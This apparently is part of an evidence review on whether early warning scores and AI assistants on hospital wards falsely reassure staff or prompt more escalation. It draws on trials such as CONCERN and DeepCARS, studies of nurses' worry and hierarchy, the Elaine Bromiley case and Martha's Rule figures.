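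Low or improving scores may also reassure staff when there is no disagreement among them. *Investigation report*, from England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, examined one patient's care and concluded that staff tended to focus on the latest measurements and that an improving score could have falsely reassured them. A scoping review of 23 articles, summarised in *Technological innovation for workload allocation in nursing care management*, found evidence that nurses rely heavily on scores rather than on assessing the patient. Neither source shows how often a low score keeps staff from calling for help.

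The doctor who says "zero he's fine" about a patient's early warning score is usually right. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores using the records of 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. When the UK's National Enarly Warning Score was below 5, 99.4% of readings were not followed by death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. But 48.5% of the readings taken in the 24 hours before such an event were also below 5. Because deterioration is rare, a low score can be good evidence that an average patient is safe without being good evidence that the hospital has found the patients who are not.

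Using AI to compute the score doesn't necessarily help. The Epic Deterioration Index, the most widely available AI score in the comparison, did worse than the UK score, which staff can add up on paper. At thresholds that caught about the same share of deteriorating patients, 6.3% of its alerts were correct, compared with 9.5% for the UK score. Another AI score, eCART, did best, at 17.3%, though Edelson and Churpek receive royalties from it. Edelson and colleagues warn that tools that miss deterioration may give staff "a false sense of security".

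Some patients deteriorate in ways that a score barely measures. The Philadelphia clinicians described children with sudden seizures or worrying changes in mental state who needed escalation, but whose scores rose only slightly or not at all. Under the Copenhagen rules, an adult who suddenly can't lift one arm but is alert, with normal breathing, pulse, temperature and blood pressure, would score 0. An AI assistant has an advantage over the score in this case because the nurse can tell it that the patient can't lift the arm.

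The Philadelphia form could also reassure people correctly. A nurse with 14 years' experience said that newer colleagues could now check that a blood pressure of 81 was normal for a two-month-old, where before there had been "a lot of anxiety related to vital signs". This presumably spared doctors some needless calls. People who argue that support increases escalation therefore have to accept that even support that works well will make some calls less likely.

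### How much a nurse's worry is worth

The doctor's argument also leaves out the nurse's worry, which is evidence. The 99.4% describes all patients with a low score, but the nurse is calling about one who worries her. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign*, measured how good nurses' worry is as evidence. Nurses on two medical and two surgical units at the Mayo Clinic rated their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and again whenever it changed. A rating of 2 or more meant the nurse thought the patient was actively deteriorating.

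Over 31,159 patient-shifts, the average risk of transfer to intensive care was 0.15% per patient-day. The risk was 2.6% after a rating of 3 or 4, and 5.8% after a 4. The likelihood ratios, the factors by which a rating multiplies the odds of transfer, were 17.8 for a 3 or 4 and 40.4 for a 4.

In the previous section's model, a reassuring answer from an assistant with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity divides the odds of going to intensive care by four. If the answer and the nurse's worry were independent evidence, a patient with a worry rating of 3 or 4 and a reassuring answer would still have more than four times the average odds. This calculation is illustrative, since nobody has measured an assistant's accuracy against this outcome. But it suggests that a very worried nurse should still call after a reassuring answer from a moderately accurate tool.

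The ratios probably exaggerate how well nurses predict, because a worried nurse calls for help and the people who come may then move the patient. In 63% of cases with a rating of 4, staff called the rapid response team within 24 hours. A review of the records partly avoids this problem. Three reviewers who did not know the ratings examined 492 events that nurses had identified as possible deterioration, and at least two agreed with the nurses on 380 (77%). Nurses with less than a year's experience were right less often (68%, against 79% for the others). The review provides little evidence about patients whose deterioration the nurses missed.

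These nurses usually reported their worry. When a rating rose to 4 during a shift, they contacted a resident, nurse practitioner or physician assistant in 98% of cases, but that person came to the bedside in only 43%. When it rose to 2, the figures were 93% and 29%. Some of those patients may have needed only a phone order. Still, the figures fit the idea that nurses' concerns are often given too little weight, and a tool might change that.

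### When the clinician and the model disagree

A tool can lead to more escalation only if it flags patients whom the staff would have missed. Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2023), in *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, tested this at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. They trained a model on vital signs, laboratory results and other data from about 22,000 earlier hospital stays. Then, on weekdays over four months, a research assistant asked nurses and doctors which of their current patients were likely to die or need intensive care before going home. The clinicians did not see the model's predictions.

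The comparison covered 960 hospital stays, 61 of which ended in death or included a transfer to intensive care. The patient counts in the last column are approximate because the researchers repeatedly drew one clinician's prediction at random for each stay and reported medians.

| Who expected death or intensive care | Hospital stays | Share with that outcome | Patients with that outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
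| Clinician and model | 11 | 60.0% | 7 |
| Model only | 23 | 34.8% | 8 |
| Clinician only | 54 | 26.5% | 14 |
| Neither | 872 | 3.7% | 32 |

About 36% of the deaths and intensive care admissions happened in stays where the clinician and the model disagreed, so how staff respond to a disagreement makes a big difference. If we assume that every prediction of high risk leads to a call, the same data give very different results under three rules.

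| Rule | Calls | Patients caught, of 61 | Needless calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call if the clinician is worried | 65 | 21 | 44 |
| Call if either the clinician or the model predicts high risk | 88 | 29 | 59 |
| Call only if the model predicts high risk | 34 | 15 | 19 |

If clinicians treat the model's warnings as an extra reason to call and ignore its reassurance, they catch about eight more patients than they would without it. If they follow it in both directions, they catch about six fewer, because they miss 14 patients they would have caught and catch eight they would have missed. If a missed case counts as nine needless calls, as in the earlier example, the errors are equivalent to 404 needless calls for clinicians alone, 347 when they call on either their own concern or the model's warning, and 433 when they follow the model.

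Much of the dispute between the two views is about which of these rules people follow in practice. The view that AI support increases escalation assumes something close to the second rule, under which support can never remove a call. The doctor who answers "zero he's fine" isn't following that rule, and the mammography experiments suggest that people don't follow it reliably, since readers recalled fewer cancers when the program had left them unmarked.

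Verma and colleagues found that issuing a warning whenever either clinicians or the model predicted deterioration would have caught 49% of the events, 16 percentage points more than clinicians alone and 24 more than the model alone. About a third of the warnings would have been correct, which the hospital's staff had said was acceptable. More than half of the events occurred in patients for whom neither had predicted deterioration, so no way of combining the predictions would have caught them. However, clinicians had to predict what would happen over the rest of a hospital stay, and might have spotted many of those patients closer to the event. Four of the researchers had co-invented a similar system that a start-up later acquired.

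### CONCERN and the rise in transfers

The best evidence for this view is the trial of CONCERN, a system designed to give nurses' worry more weight. The software infers nurses' concern from how they keep records. A patient's score rises when a nurse measures vital signs every two hours though ward policy requires it every six, or withholds a heart drug because the patient's pulse is unusually low. Every hour the system updates a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name on the list that nurses and doctors see when they log in.

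Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomised 74 wards and intensive care units in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Only half showed the icon, and the rules for escalation stayed the same in both groups. The trial included 60,893 hospital stays between 2020 and 2022, and *Nature Medicine* published the final paper in April 2025.

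| First event in the stay | With CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 35.6% lower |
| Unanticipated transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 | no significant difference |

NEJM Journal Watch puts the death rates at 0.55% and 0.95%, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. *How AI Uses Nurses' Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals* (Casey, 2025), a news article from one of the universities involved, counts the extra transfers as timely escalation. That is the obvious interpretation, since more patients reached intensive care and fewer died. Edelson and colleagues report similar effects from an earlier version of eCART, with more and earlier transfers, more frequent vital sign checks and fewer deaths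 among patients at elevated risk.

The way the trial counted deaths weakens this somewhat. The analysis included only the first event in each stay, so it counted a patient who moved to intensive care and died there as a transfer, not a death. More transfers could reduce the recorded deaths without saving anyone. But the raw figures show about four fewer deaths per 1,000 stays with CONCERN and only about two more transfers. Even if all the additional transferred patients had died in intensive care, roughly half the difference in deaths would remain. A comparison of all hospital deaths, including those that followed another event, would be better evidence.

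The trial also did not report how often staff called a doctor or a rapid response team. Calls probably rose, because someone has to arrange a transfer, but the icon may also have worked by prompting doctors to check on patients without being called. The hospitals that tested CONCERN had also helped develop it, so it may work less well elsewhere.

CONCERN is only partly comparable to an AI assistant. Its score depends on what nurses do, so it will seldom contradict a nurse who is acting on her worry. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* quotes Rossetti as saying that it makes "nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team". An assistant gives its own opinion, and usually only the person who asked sees it.

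The two kinds of tool could also interact badly. If an assistant reassured the nurse in the invented example and she went back to routine checks, CONCERN might register the change as reduced concern and keep the icon green. The green icon would then look to a doctor like independent evidence that the patient was well, although it resulted from the assistant's reply. This is speculation, but hospitals that use both should consider it.

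### When fewer escalations are good news

In CONCERN a rise in transfers looked like success. At Stanford, researchers counted a fall in escalations as success, and both may be right.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) evaluated alerts based on the Epic Deterioration Index on four general medical units. When a patient's score passed a threshold (65, according to Edelson and colleagues), an alert prompted nurses and physicians to follow a joint procedure. The study used a regression discontinuity design, comparing patients who scored just above the threshold, and so triggered an alert, with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be about equally ill, so a sharp difference in outcomes at the threshold would probably be due to the alert.

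Of 9,938 patients admitted, 963 were close enough to the threshold for the main analysis. Among patients at the threshold, escalations were 10.4 percentage points less common in those who triggered the alert (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1), so the effect may be large or close to zero.

"Escalation" here means a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest, so the measure combines calls for help with an emergency they are meant to prevent. A fall in this number is hard to interpret, as the invented patient shows. If the doctor comes at two o'clock, recognises pneumonia and starts antibiotics, the patient may never need the emergency team, and the study would count no escalation. It would also count none if the nurse waited because of a reassuring answer and the patient went for hours without treatment, but got through the night without a cardiac arrest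 or a call to the team.

At Stanford, better early care is the more plausible explanation, because the alert brought nurses and physicians together. A nurse who discusses a patient with a physician has already escalated in the ordinary sense, and these early conversations may have prevented later emergencies. The main outcome did not include deaths, though, so one can't rule out that staff were calling the team too rarely.

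The comparison also cannot rule out false reassurance. The difference between patients with and without an alert would be the same whether the alert helped those just above the threshold or its absence harmed those just below it, for example because staff took the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient could wait. A comparison with patients who had the same scores before the hospital introduced the alerts would help to separate these two explanations.

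### A display without a required response

The Stanford alert came with a procedure, but a University of Virginia trial tested what happens when staff mostly just see the risk. Its display, CoMET, uses heart monitoring, laboratory results and vital signs to estimate every 15 minutes how far a patient's risk has risen above normal. *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021), the trial's protocol, describes how researchers divided the rooms of an 85-bed heart floor into 14 clusters and randomised the clusters again every two months to show the display or not. They expected about 10,400 admissions over 20 months.

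If the score rose by 2 or more within three hours, the guidelines suggested that a nurse assess the patient and consider alerting a doctor or nurse practitioner, but staff did not have to respond. The main outcome was the number of hours without an emergency such as an unplanned transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or death. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as negative because the passive display did not improve patient outcomes.

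Like the Virginia display, CONCERN's icon did not require a response, so its results do not fit well with the explanation that information helps only when it comes with a duty to act. The two systems' results may differ because of what they measured, because of the patients, or because the same Virginia staff looked after rooms with and without the display and may have changed how they treated everyone. A null result for all patients together could also hide benefits for those with a rising score and harm to those with a reassuringly flat one. The protocol's listed outcomes include a comparison by the patient's sex but none by the displayed risk.

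Sending warnings directly to the staff who respond to them isn't always enough. *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* tested this with 571 patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital. The rapid response team received alerts for about half of the patients, and the researchers hid the alerts for the rest. The rate of transfer to intensive care was nearly the same in both groups, at 17.8% with the alerts and 18.2% without. Verma and colleagues cite a review of 18 studies of automated deterioration systems, only four of which reported significantly better patient outcomes.

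### Patients who trigger no warning

The patients harmed by false reassurance would be those who deteriorated while the system showed them as low risk. Most of these studies provide little evidence about that group because they either combine its outcomes with everyone else's or leave it out.

| Study | How patients shown as low risk enter the results |
|---|---|
| CONCERN | In the total, without separate results for green, yellow and red |
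| Stanford | Only those just below the alert threshold, as the comparison group |
| Virginia | In the total, with no comparison by displayed risk among the planned outcomes |
| Korean non-randomised trial | Left out |
| Korean staggered rollout | In the total |
| VITAL-MD, Korea (results due in 2027) | As a secondary comparison |

The three Korean studies concern DeepCARS, an AI score that predicts cardiac arrest from four vital signs. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, 2,906 of 35,627 admissions triggered an alert. Cardiac arrests were about half as common among alerted patients whom clinicians reassessed or treated within 24 hours as among the other alerted patients (1.06% against 2.07%). Clinicians chose whom to reassess, so the groups may have differed from the start. The comparison excludes the other 32,721 admissions,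 which triggered no alert.

Verma and colleagues report that Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor, the system described in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020), reduced deaths among high-risk patients at 19 Californian hospitals. Because this result concerns cases where the system gives a warning, it doesn't show what happens when the system gives none.

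The CONCERN trial's reporting checklist, in the supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024), marks methods for subgroup analyses as not applicable. Splitting the results by colour would take care, because a patient's colour can change every hour and the system may change which patients get worse. But the software could have computed the score for patients in the usual-care units without showing it. Researchers could then compare patients with a green score across the two kinds of unit, to see whether those whose doctors and nurses saw the green icon got help later than the others.

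People who hold this view can reasonably reply that the overall effect is what matters to patients. The CONCERN figures include everyone with a green icon, and recorded deaths still fell. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* also counted every eligible patient, across 164,761 admissions to three Korean hospitals that introduced DeepCARS at different times. Cardiac arrests on the wards fell by 21% and deaths in hospital by 15%. If low scores did harm some patients in these hospitals, the benefits to others probably outweighed that harm, although the Korean study was not randomised and other changes may have contributed to its results.

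Even if scoring systems lead to more escalation overall, AI assistants may not. Scoring systems check every patient, and much of their benefit may come from finding patients nobody is worried about. An assistant that only answers questions has fewer chances to prompt a call for help that nobody was considering, and more of its reassurance goes to clinicians who were close to calling.

Most deteriorations may also occur in the low-risk group. At the Stanford threshold of 65, the Epic index would have picked up only 30% of the deteriorations in the Yale data, and the other 70% would have happened in patients without an alert. A study of false reassurance needs to test whether staff watch such patients less closely because there is no alert.

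The VITAL-MD trial may give a first indication of whether low AI scores falsely reassure staff. Kim and colleagues randomised the order in which four Korean hospitals switched from conventional scores to DeepCARS, and planned to include about 72,700 patients. The main analysis covers only the roughly 7,000 expected to trigger an alert, on the grounds that cardiac arrest is very rare in the rest. But a secondary analysis will also compare outcomes before and after the switch for the other 65,700 or so. If cardiac arrests become more common among them once staff can see the AI's low scores, that would be a reason to suspect false reassurance.

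## The view that hierarchy and workload decide who calls for help

Supporters of the first two views disagree about whether AI answers make clinicians more or less likely to escalate, but both groups assume that a clinician who believes a patient is in danger will usually call. Supporters of a third view doubt this. Ward staff often know that a patient is getting worse and still don't call, because the last doctor they woke was rude or because other patients need them more urgently. An AI assistant can change what a nurse thinks about a breathing rate, but it can't change how the registrar responds to a call or how many nurses are on shift. If most missed calls happen for these reasons, AI answers will make little difference to escalation, whether they are reassuring or alarming.

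### Knowing and not calling

The view depends on a distinction between failures of recognition, where nobody realises that the patient is deteriorating, and failures to act, where someone realises but nobody calls for help. An assistant's answer can directly affect recognition, but its effect on action is less obvious.

*What stops hospital clinical staff from following protocols?* (Shearer, Marshall and colleagues, 2012) came closest to measuring the split. In the hospitals of one Australian city health service, about 4% of audited patients had vital signs abnormal enough to require a call to the rapid response team, and 42% of those patients had not received the right response. Among staff looking after the unstable patients, 69% had recognised that their patient met the criteria, and 76% were quite or very concerned. In interviews, 91 staff gave mainly social and cultural reasons for not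 calling. One was fear of being seen as not coping, according to *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*.

By their own account, only about three in ten of these staff had failed to recognise the danger. The true share may be higher, because people have some reason to say they had noticed an abnormal chart when a researcher has just asked them about it.

A Dutch study suggests a different explanation. In *Delayed recognition of deterioration of patients in general wards*, Van Galen, Struik and colleagues (2016) looked for the root causes of 49 unplanned admissions to intensive care and concluded that when staff recognised deterioration late, the main reason was human error in monitoring. Staff had monitored vital signs as the doctor instructed in only 40% of the patients.

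The two studies disagree partly because they could detect different things. Shearer and colleagues identified unstable patients only from measurements on the chart, so they missed any whom staff had not measured. Van Galen and colleagues counted missing measurements, but an investigator reading records afterwards can see a missing blood pressure much more easily than a nurse's reluctance to phone. Neither study gives a general estimate of the share of failures that are social. HSIB's *Recognising and responding to critically unwell patients*, a report by England's hospital safety investigators, cites a review of 31 investigations in which 65% mentioned a failure to escalate. Missed observations and wrongly calculated scores were also common, and one investigation can mention all of these, so the 65% is not that share either.

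In the Mayo Clinic study of nurses' worry, nurses nearly always contacted a clinician when they gave their worry the highest rating, but the clinician came to the bedside less than half the time. After a few calls that bring no one to the bedside, a nurse may reasonably conclude that calling is pointless.

### Speaking up

Researchers use the term "speaking up" for voicing a safety concern to colleagues, especially more senior ones. Much of their work builds on that of Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies organisations. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson defined psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". The risk is that colleagues will see the person as ignorant, incompetent or troublesome. A nurse takes that risk by waking a surgeon about what turns out to be only pain, and can usually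 avoid it by waiting until morning.

An earlier hospital study, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996), found that units with better leadership and teamwork had more recorded drug errors. Edmondson attributed this to nurses there being more willing to report errors. The study covered only eight units, so it can't settle the matter, but it suggests that the ward with the most recorded missed calls or incident reports may be the one where staff feel able to speak up.

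Jones, Baldwin and colleagues (2006) surveyed nurses at a Melbourne hospital for *Nurses' attitudes to a medical emergency team service in a teaching hospital*. Only 2% reported holding back calls to the emergency team for fear that someone would criticise their care, and another 10% feared being told that the patient wasn't ill enough. Both figures are low if fear is the main reason nurses don't call. But 72% would call the ward's covering doctor before the team, although under the protocol they were supposed to call the team. Habit and respect for the usual chain of command may keep people from calling even when they aren't afraid.

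People's survey answers can also differ greatly from what they do. In an experiment by Hofling and colleagues, *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), an unknown doctor phoned 22 nurses on real wards and told each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug whose label put the maximum daily dose at 10 mg. Twenty-one of the nurses were about to give it when the researchers stepped in. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, 10 predicted that they would refuse.

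Rank and Jacobson (1977) repeated the experiment in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, but used a drug that the nurses knew and let them talk to colleagues as they normally would. Only 2 of 18 were prepared to give the overdose. This counts against the strongest version of the hierarchy view, because the doctor still outranked the nurses, but nurses who understood the danger and could discuss it mostly didn't obey. If knowledge can help nurses refuse an order, correct information from an AI assistant might help a junior nurse to object, while false reassurance might take away her grounds for objecting.

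The best evidence that hierarchy matters apart from knowledge comes from a randomised simulation by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014), *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up*. Fifty-five medical students assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged some of them to speak up and discouraged the others, then made a planned mistake. Of the encouraged students, 23 of 28 (82%) spoke up, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) of the discouraged students. Because the students were assigned at random, the two groups presumably knew about the same amount of surgery, so the difference came from the surgeon's manner.

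That is a large effect from a few minutes of behaviour. But medical students are at the bottom of the hierarchy, and they had to contradict a surgeon who was standing next to them. A night nurse who phones a doctor is asking for help rather than correcting a mistake, and a protocol may require the call. The experiment supports the claim that hierarchy can silence people who might otherwise speak, but it didn't measure how many ward calls hierarchy prevents.

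### The death of Elaine Bromiley

On 29 March 2005 Elaine Bromiley, aged 37, went into a private clinic in England for a routine sinus operation. Michael Harmer, a professor of anaesthetics, reconstructed the morning in an independent review that year. Soon after she received the anaesthetic, at about 8:35, the anaesthetist found that he could not keep her airway open. By 8:39 her oxygen saturation had fallen to about 40%, when it should have been above 95%. A second anaesthetist and the surgeon came to help, and the three consultants spent many minutes trying to get a breathing tube into her windpipe. When doctors can neither insert a tube nor get oxygen into the lungs another way, the accepted emergency treatment is to cut an opening in the front of the neck, but the consultants did not do this. Bromiley never woke up and died 13 days later.

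The nurses had recognised the emergency. One fetched the equipment for opening the windpipe and announced that it was there. Another phoned intensive care to arrange a bed. In the training film *Just a Routine Operation*, the patient's husband, airline pilot Martin Bromiley, says that when this nurse told the consultants a bed was available, they looked at her as if she was overreacting, so she went back to the phone and cancelled it. Two nurses later said that they had known what needed to happen but had not known how to raise it.

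This case gives people who hold the hierarchy view a very clear example. The nurses already had the right answer, so better information would not have helped them, and three experienced consultants were in the room.

The cancelled bed is harder to classify, though. The nurse did escalate, but she reversed the call when people who were supposed to know better reacted calmly. Perhaps their reaction persuaded her that the danger was less than she thought, in which case it worked like the false reassurance in the mammography experiments. Or perhaps she was still sure and deferred to their rank. The account doesn't make clear which happened. The difference matters for AI because an assistant could persuade a nurse that she is wrong, but it has no rank for her to defer to unless someone with rank quotes it.

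### Fifty-five hours on Oxford wards

One death in an operating theatre can't show what ordinary wards are like. In the Oxford study, which cited earlier research showing that staff feared seeming unable to cope, five observers spent 55 hours on 12 medical and surgical wards at two hospitals in one NHS trust. They watched for escalations and asked nurses which patient worried them most.

On one ward the observers saw a tense exchange in which a doctor "storms off" after telling a nurse that they would have to disagree. Nobody involved lacked information about a patient, but the observers wrote in their field notes that it would be "difficult for someone not confident to escalate problems" to a person so dismissive.

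More often, staff had trouble finding out who was responsible. Hospitals sometimes put patients on another specialty's ward when their own is full, and staff call these patients outliers. One nurse coordinator phoned three different doctors to get a single outlier reviewed. In a case from the medical notes, a patient's oxygen level dropped at 11 p.m. The nurse called a junior doctor, who told her to call intensive care. Intensive care told her to call the ear, nose and throat team, which didn't answer. Intensive care eventually came at the junior doctor's request, and the two specialties then disagreed about whether the patient needed an opening in the windpipe. The nurse already knew the patient was in danger, and an AI assistant could not have told her which of the three teams would come.

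The observers also met staff who worried about patients whose early warning scores did not trigger a response. On one ward, the two sickest patients had bleeding in the gullet. They scored low because their measurements were stable, but staff thought they were the most likely to deteriorate. Elsewhere, doctors and a dietician discussed a patient they called "medically OK" but "not out of the woods". Staff in these cases had recognised a risk that the score left out, and they would have had no high score to cite when phoning for help.

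Some of what the observers saw fits the other views better. Staff often did not escalate again when a patient's abnormal measurements stayed at the same level, and the researchers found this a bigger problem than spotting the first abnormality. Getting used to an abnormal number is a failure of recognition, or close to one, and an AI assistant could reduce or worsen this habit depending on whether it treated a stable abnormality as good news. Hierarchy didn't always hinder escalation either. A nurse who reported that a patient had passed only 100 ml of urine in 11 hours said the doctors acted very quickly.

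An obvious weakness of the observations is that the staff knew about them. One nurse who realised that the observers were interested in scores tapped a registrar on the shoulder to report a few abnormal readings. The observers also saw no deterioration that staff had failed to detect during the 55 hours, so they recorded plenty of friction but could not say how many patients it harmed.

### Staffing

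Workload is the other part of this view, and nurses on the Oxford wards readily blamed it. One described a Saturday when she was the only permanent staff member on her ward. Two of the others were agency nurses, and a third colleague didn't know the door codes or where anything was. On such a shift, a nurse may not have time to notice that a patient has got worse, let alone spend twenty minutes on the phone about it.

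The statistical evidence is weaker than these accounts suggest. Smith, Redfern and colleagues, in *The association between nurse staffing levels and a failure to respond*, used the records of 138,133 patients on 32 wards of one English hospital between 2012 and 2015. When a patient's early warning score was above 7, the hospital's protocol required a doctor within 30 minutes. The records did not show doctors' visits, so the researchers instead counted a failure to respond if, four hours later, the score had not improved enough and the patient had not gone to intensive care or been placed on an end-of-life pathway.

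By that measure, staff responded to only 50% of these very high scores. Failures to respond were less common when patients received more hours of registered nursing per day (rate ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 0.99). If the ratio refers to one extra hour, as seems likely, that hour would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 49%. The wards averaged 4.75 hours, so this small gain would require about 21% more registered nursing time.

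For nursing assistants the ratio was 0.99 (0.96 to 1.01). Smith and colleagues conclude that registered nurses affect the response and assistants don't, which makes sense because assistants have less training in deciding what to do. But the two estimates are so close that the data are hardly enough to tell them apart. For scores above 6, where the researchers allowed 16 hours, they found no association with either group's staffing.

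The substitute measure may hide a larger effect. Even if a nurse called and a doctor came at once, the study would count a failure if the patient was just as ill four hours later. A patient who got better without any help would count as a response. Errors like these tend to make a real association look weaker. The hospital also didn't record when it moved nurses between wards mid-shift. Workload may well prevent calls, but this study, which the researchers believed was the first of its kind, found only a slight association between workload and whether patients had improved four hours later.

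HSIB's investigation better illustrates how workload and reassurance can combine. A 58-year-old woman came to an emergency department with severe abdominal pain 13 days after surgery for a perforated ulcer. At 8:10 p.m. a nurse who had just started a shift wrote that the patient's blood pressure had "improved" and her pulse had "reduced" to 114. Half an hour later the patient went to a surgical ward, where staff repeatedly failed to get a blood pressure reading. They tried to reach a junior doctor, who was busy in the operating theatres. The nurse in charge contacted the critical care outreach team at 11 p.m., and the patient died after a few hours in intensive care. HSIB also found that hospitals may not have enough medical staff to follow the early warning score's escalation rules. The case doesn't show whether a more accurate assessment at 8:10 p.m. or an available doctor at 9:30 p.m.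 would have saved her, and she may have needed both.

### A calming answer on an unfriendly ward

Reassuring AI answers could do harm even if the hierarchy view correctly explains most missed calls, because false reassurance prevents calls that staff would otherwise have made. Even if fear and workload explain all 55 missing calls in the Copenhagen review, an AI answer could have prevented some of the 75 calls nurses made.

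A social cost may actually make those calls easier to prevent. The earlier model of the nurse's threshold for calling left out criticism. If she expects some when the patient turns out to be fine, the threshold becomes:

*t* = (needless call + criticism) ÷ (needless call + criticism + missed case)

As before, count the harm of a needless call as 1 and the harm of a missed case as 9. On a friendly ward, criticism adds nothing to the harm of a needless call, so the threshold for calling is 10%. On an unfriendly ward, suppose it adds 2, which raises the threshold to 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. The assistant has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the nurse trusts its answers as much as that accuracy justifies. All of these numbers are invented.

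| | Without the assistant, she calls if the risk is above | A reassuring answer stops her call if she had put the risk between |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly ward | 10% | 10% and 31% |
| Unfriendly ward | 25% | 25% and 57% |
| Unfriendly ward, where ignoring the answer doubles the criticism | 25% | 25% and 69% |

The hierarchy view is right about a nurse who puts the risk of deterioration at 20%. On the unfriendly ward she wouldn't have called anyway, so a reassuring answer changes nothing. But if a nurse puts the risk at 40%, reassurance lowers her estimate to about 14%. She still calls on the friendly ward, but not on the unfriendly ward, where she would have called without the reassurance. The assistant can therefore still cause harm where nurses fear criticism, and the patients harmed there are more likely to be deteriorating than those harmed on the friendly ward.

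The last row adds a deterrent created by the AI's answer. If the patient turns out to be fine, a colleague can ask why the nurse called when even the AI's answer was reassuring. The answer also gives a nurse who dreads the call an excuse not to make it. She can tell herself, or write in the notes, that she checked, and expect less blame if the patient collapses. In the model, that would lower the personal penalty for a missed case and further raise the threshold for calling.

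The same logic applies to alarming answers. On the unfriendly ward, the nurse who put the risk at 20% would raise her estimate to 50% after a warning, and call. If she can also tell the doctor that the assistant advised the call, she may expect no criticism, and her threshold for calling drops back to 10%. She would then call after a warning even about a patient whose risk she had put at only 3%, so being able to cite the assistant would also lead to needless calls.

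Most of this is inference. Researchers and witnesses have seen each of these effects with scores, habits of thought or other people, but apparently nobody has yet documented one on a ward with an AI assistant.

| Possible effect | What somebody has observed | With an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance supplies an excuse | Oxford nurses justified inaction because an abnormal reading was usual for that patient | Inferred |
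| A colleague quotes it to overrule a nurse | A doctor dismissed a nurse's worry because the score was zero | Inferred |
| Reassurance undoes a call already made | The nurse cancelled Elaine Bromiley's intensive care bed after seeing the consultants' reaction | Inferred |
| A warning gives the caller cover | Nurses in Philadelphia quoted high scores to doubtful doctors | Inferred |

The first row is the least certain, even without AI. A nurse who calls a reading normal for the patient may believe it, and an observer can't easily tell an excuse from a mistake. Quoting a tool to overrule someone is easier to observe because it happens aloud. An AI assistant's answer may have less authority than a hospital's official score, but that may not matter to a doctor who wants to end a conversation at 3 a.m.

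A nervous nurse might also ask the assistant instead of a colleague. The assistant won't show impatience at a silly question, which is a real advantage for someone afraid of looking incompetent, and it might help her put her worry into words before she phones. But the nurse in charge, if asked, might have walked over and looked at the patient. The nurses in Rank and Jacobson's experiment had the chance to talk to colleagues. The design can't separate the effect of that chance from the effect of their knowledge of the drug, but it would be a pity to lose it.

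### Martha's Rule

Hospital staff in England can now call Martha's Rule helplines without first persuading the nurse or doctor in charge. The rule is named after Martha Mills, who died in 2021, aged 13, after injuring her pancreas in a fall from her bike and developing sepsis in hospital. Staff did not respond to her family's concerns about her condition. A coroner ruled in 2022 that she would probably have survived if she had gone to intensive care earlier, according to NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026).

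Under Martha's Rule, staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Patients, families and carers who think nobody is responding to a deterioration can phone for an urgent review. Staff can use the same route to bring in a different team when their own isn't acting.

The latest official figures with outcomes are in NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), which covers September 2024 to March 2026.

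| Who called | Calls | Calls about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 (29%) |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 (20%) |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 (60%) |
| **Total** | **13,481** | **4,336 (32%)** |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 (13%) led to a transfer, for example to intensive care, or a referral to a specialist. Another 1,930 (45%) led to other changes in treatment, such as antibiotics, fluids or a scan. The remaining 42% led to documented advice and no change. Many of the other calls were also useful, since 3,340 concerned clinical problems such as delayed tests or medication. The total number of calls has kept rising, reaching more than 19,000 by July 2026, with a record 1,678 in that month, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026).

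The staff calls are the most relevant to the hierarchy view. In 1,153 cases, a member of staff was worried about a patient who really was deteriorating, and thought the ordinary route had failed. In a statement that NHS England published, Martha's parents took the staff calls as a sign that rank, bad communication and doctors who dislike being questioned still shape everyday care. The calls show that such cases exist, but they average only about 60 a month across all the participating hospitals. Either the ordinary route usually works, or the fear that stops people from ringing a consultant also stops them from ringing the helpline, and we can't tell from the figures which is true.

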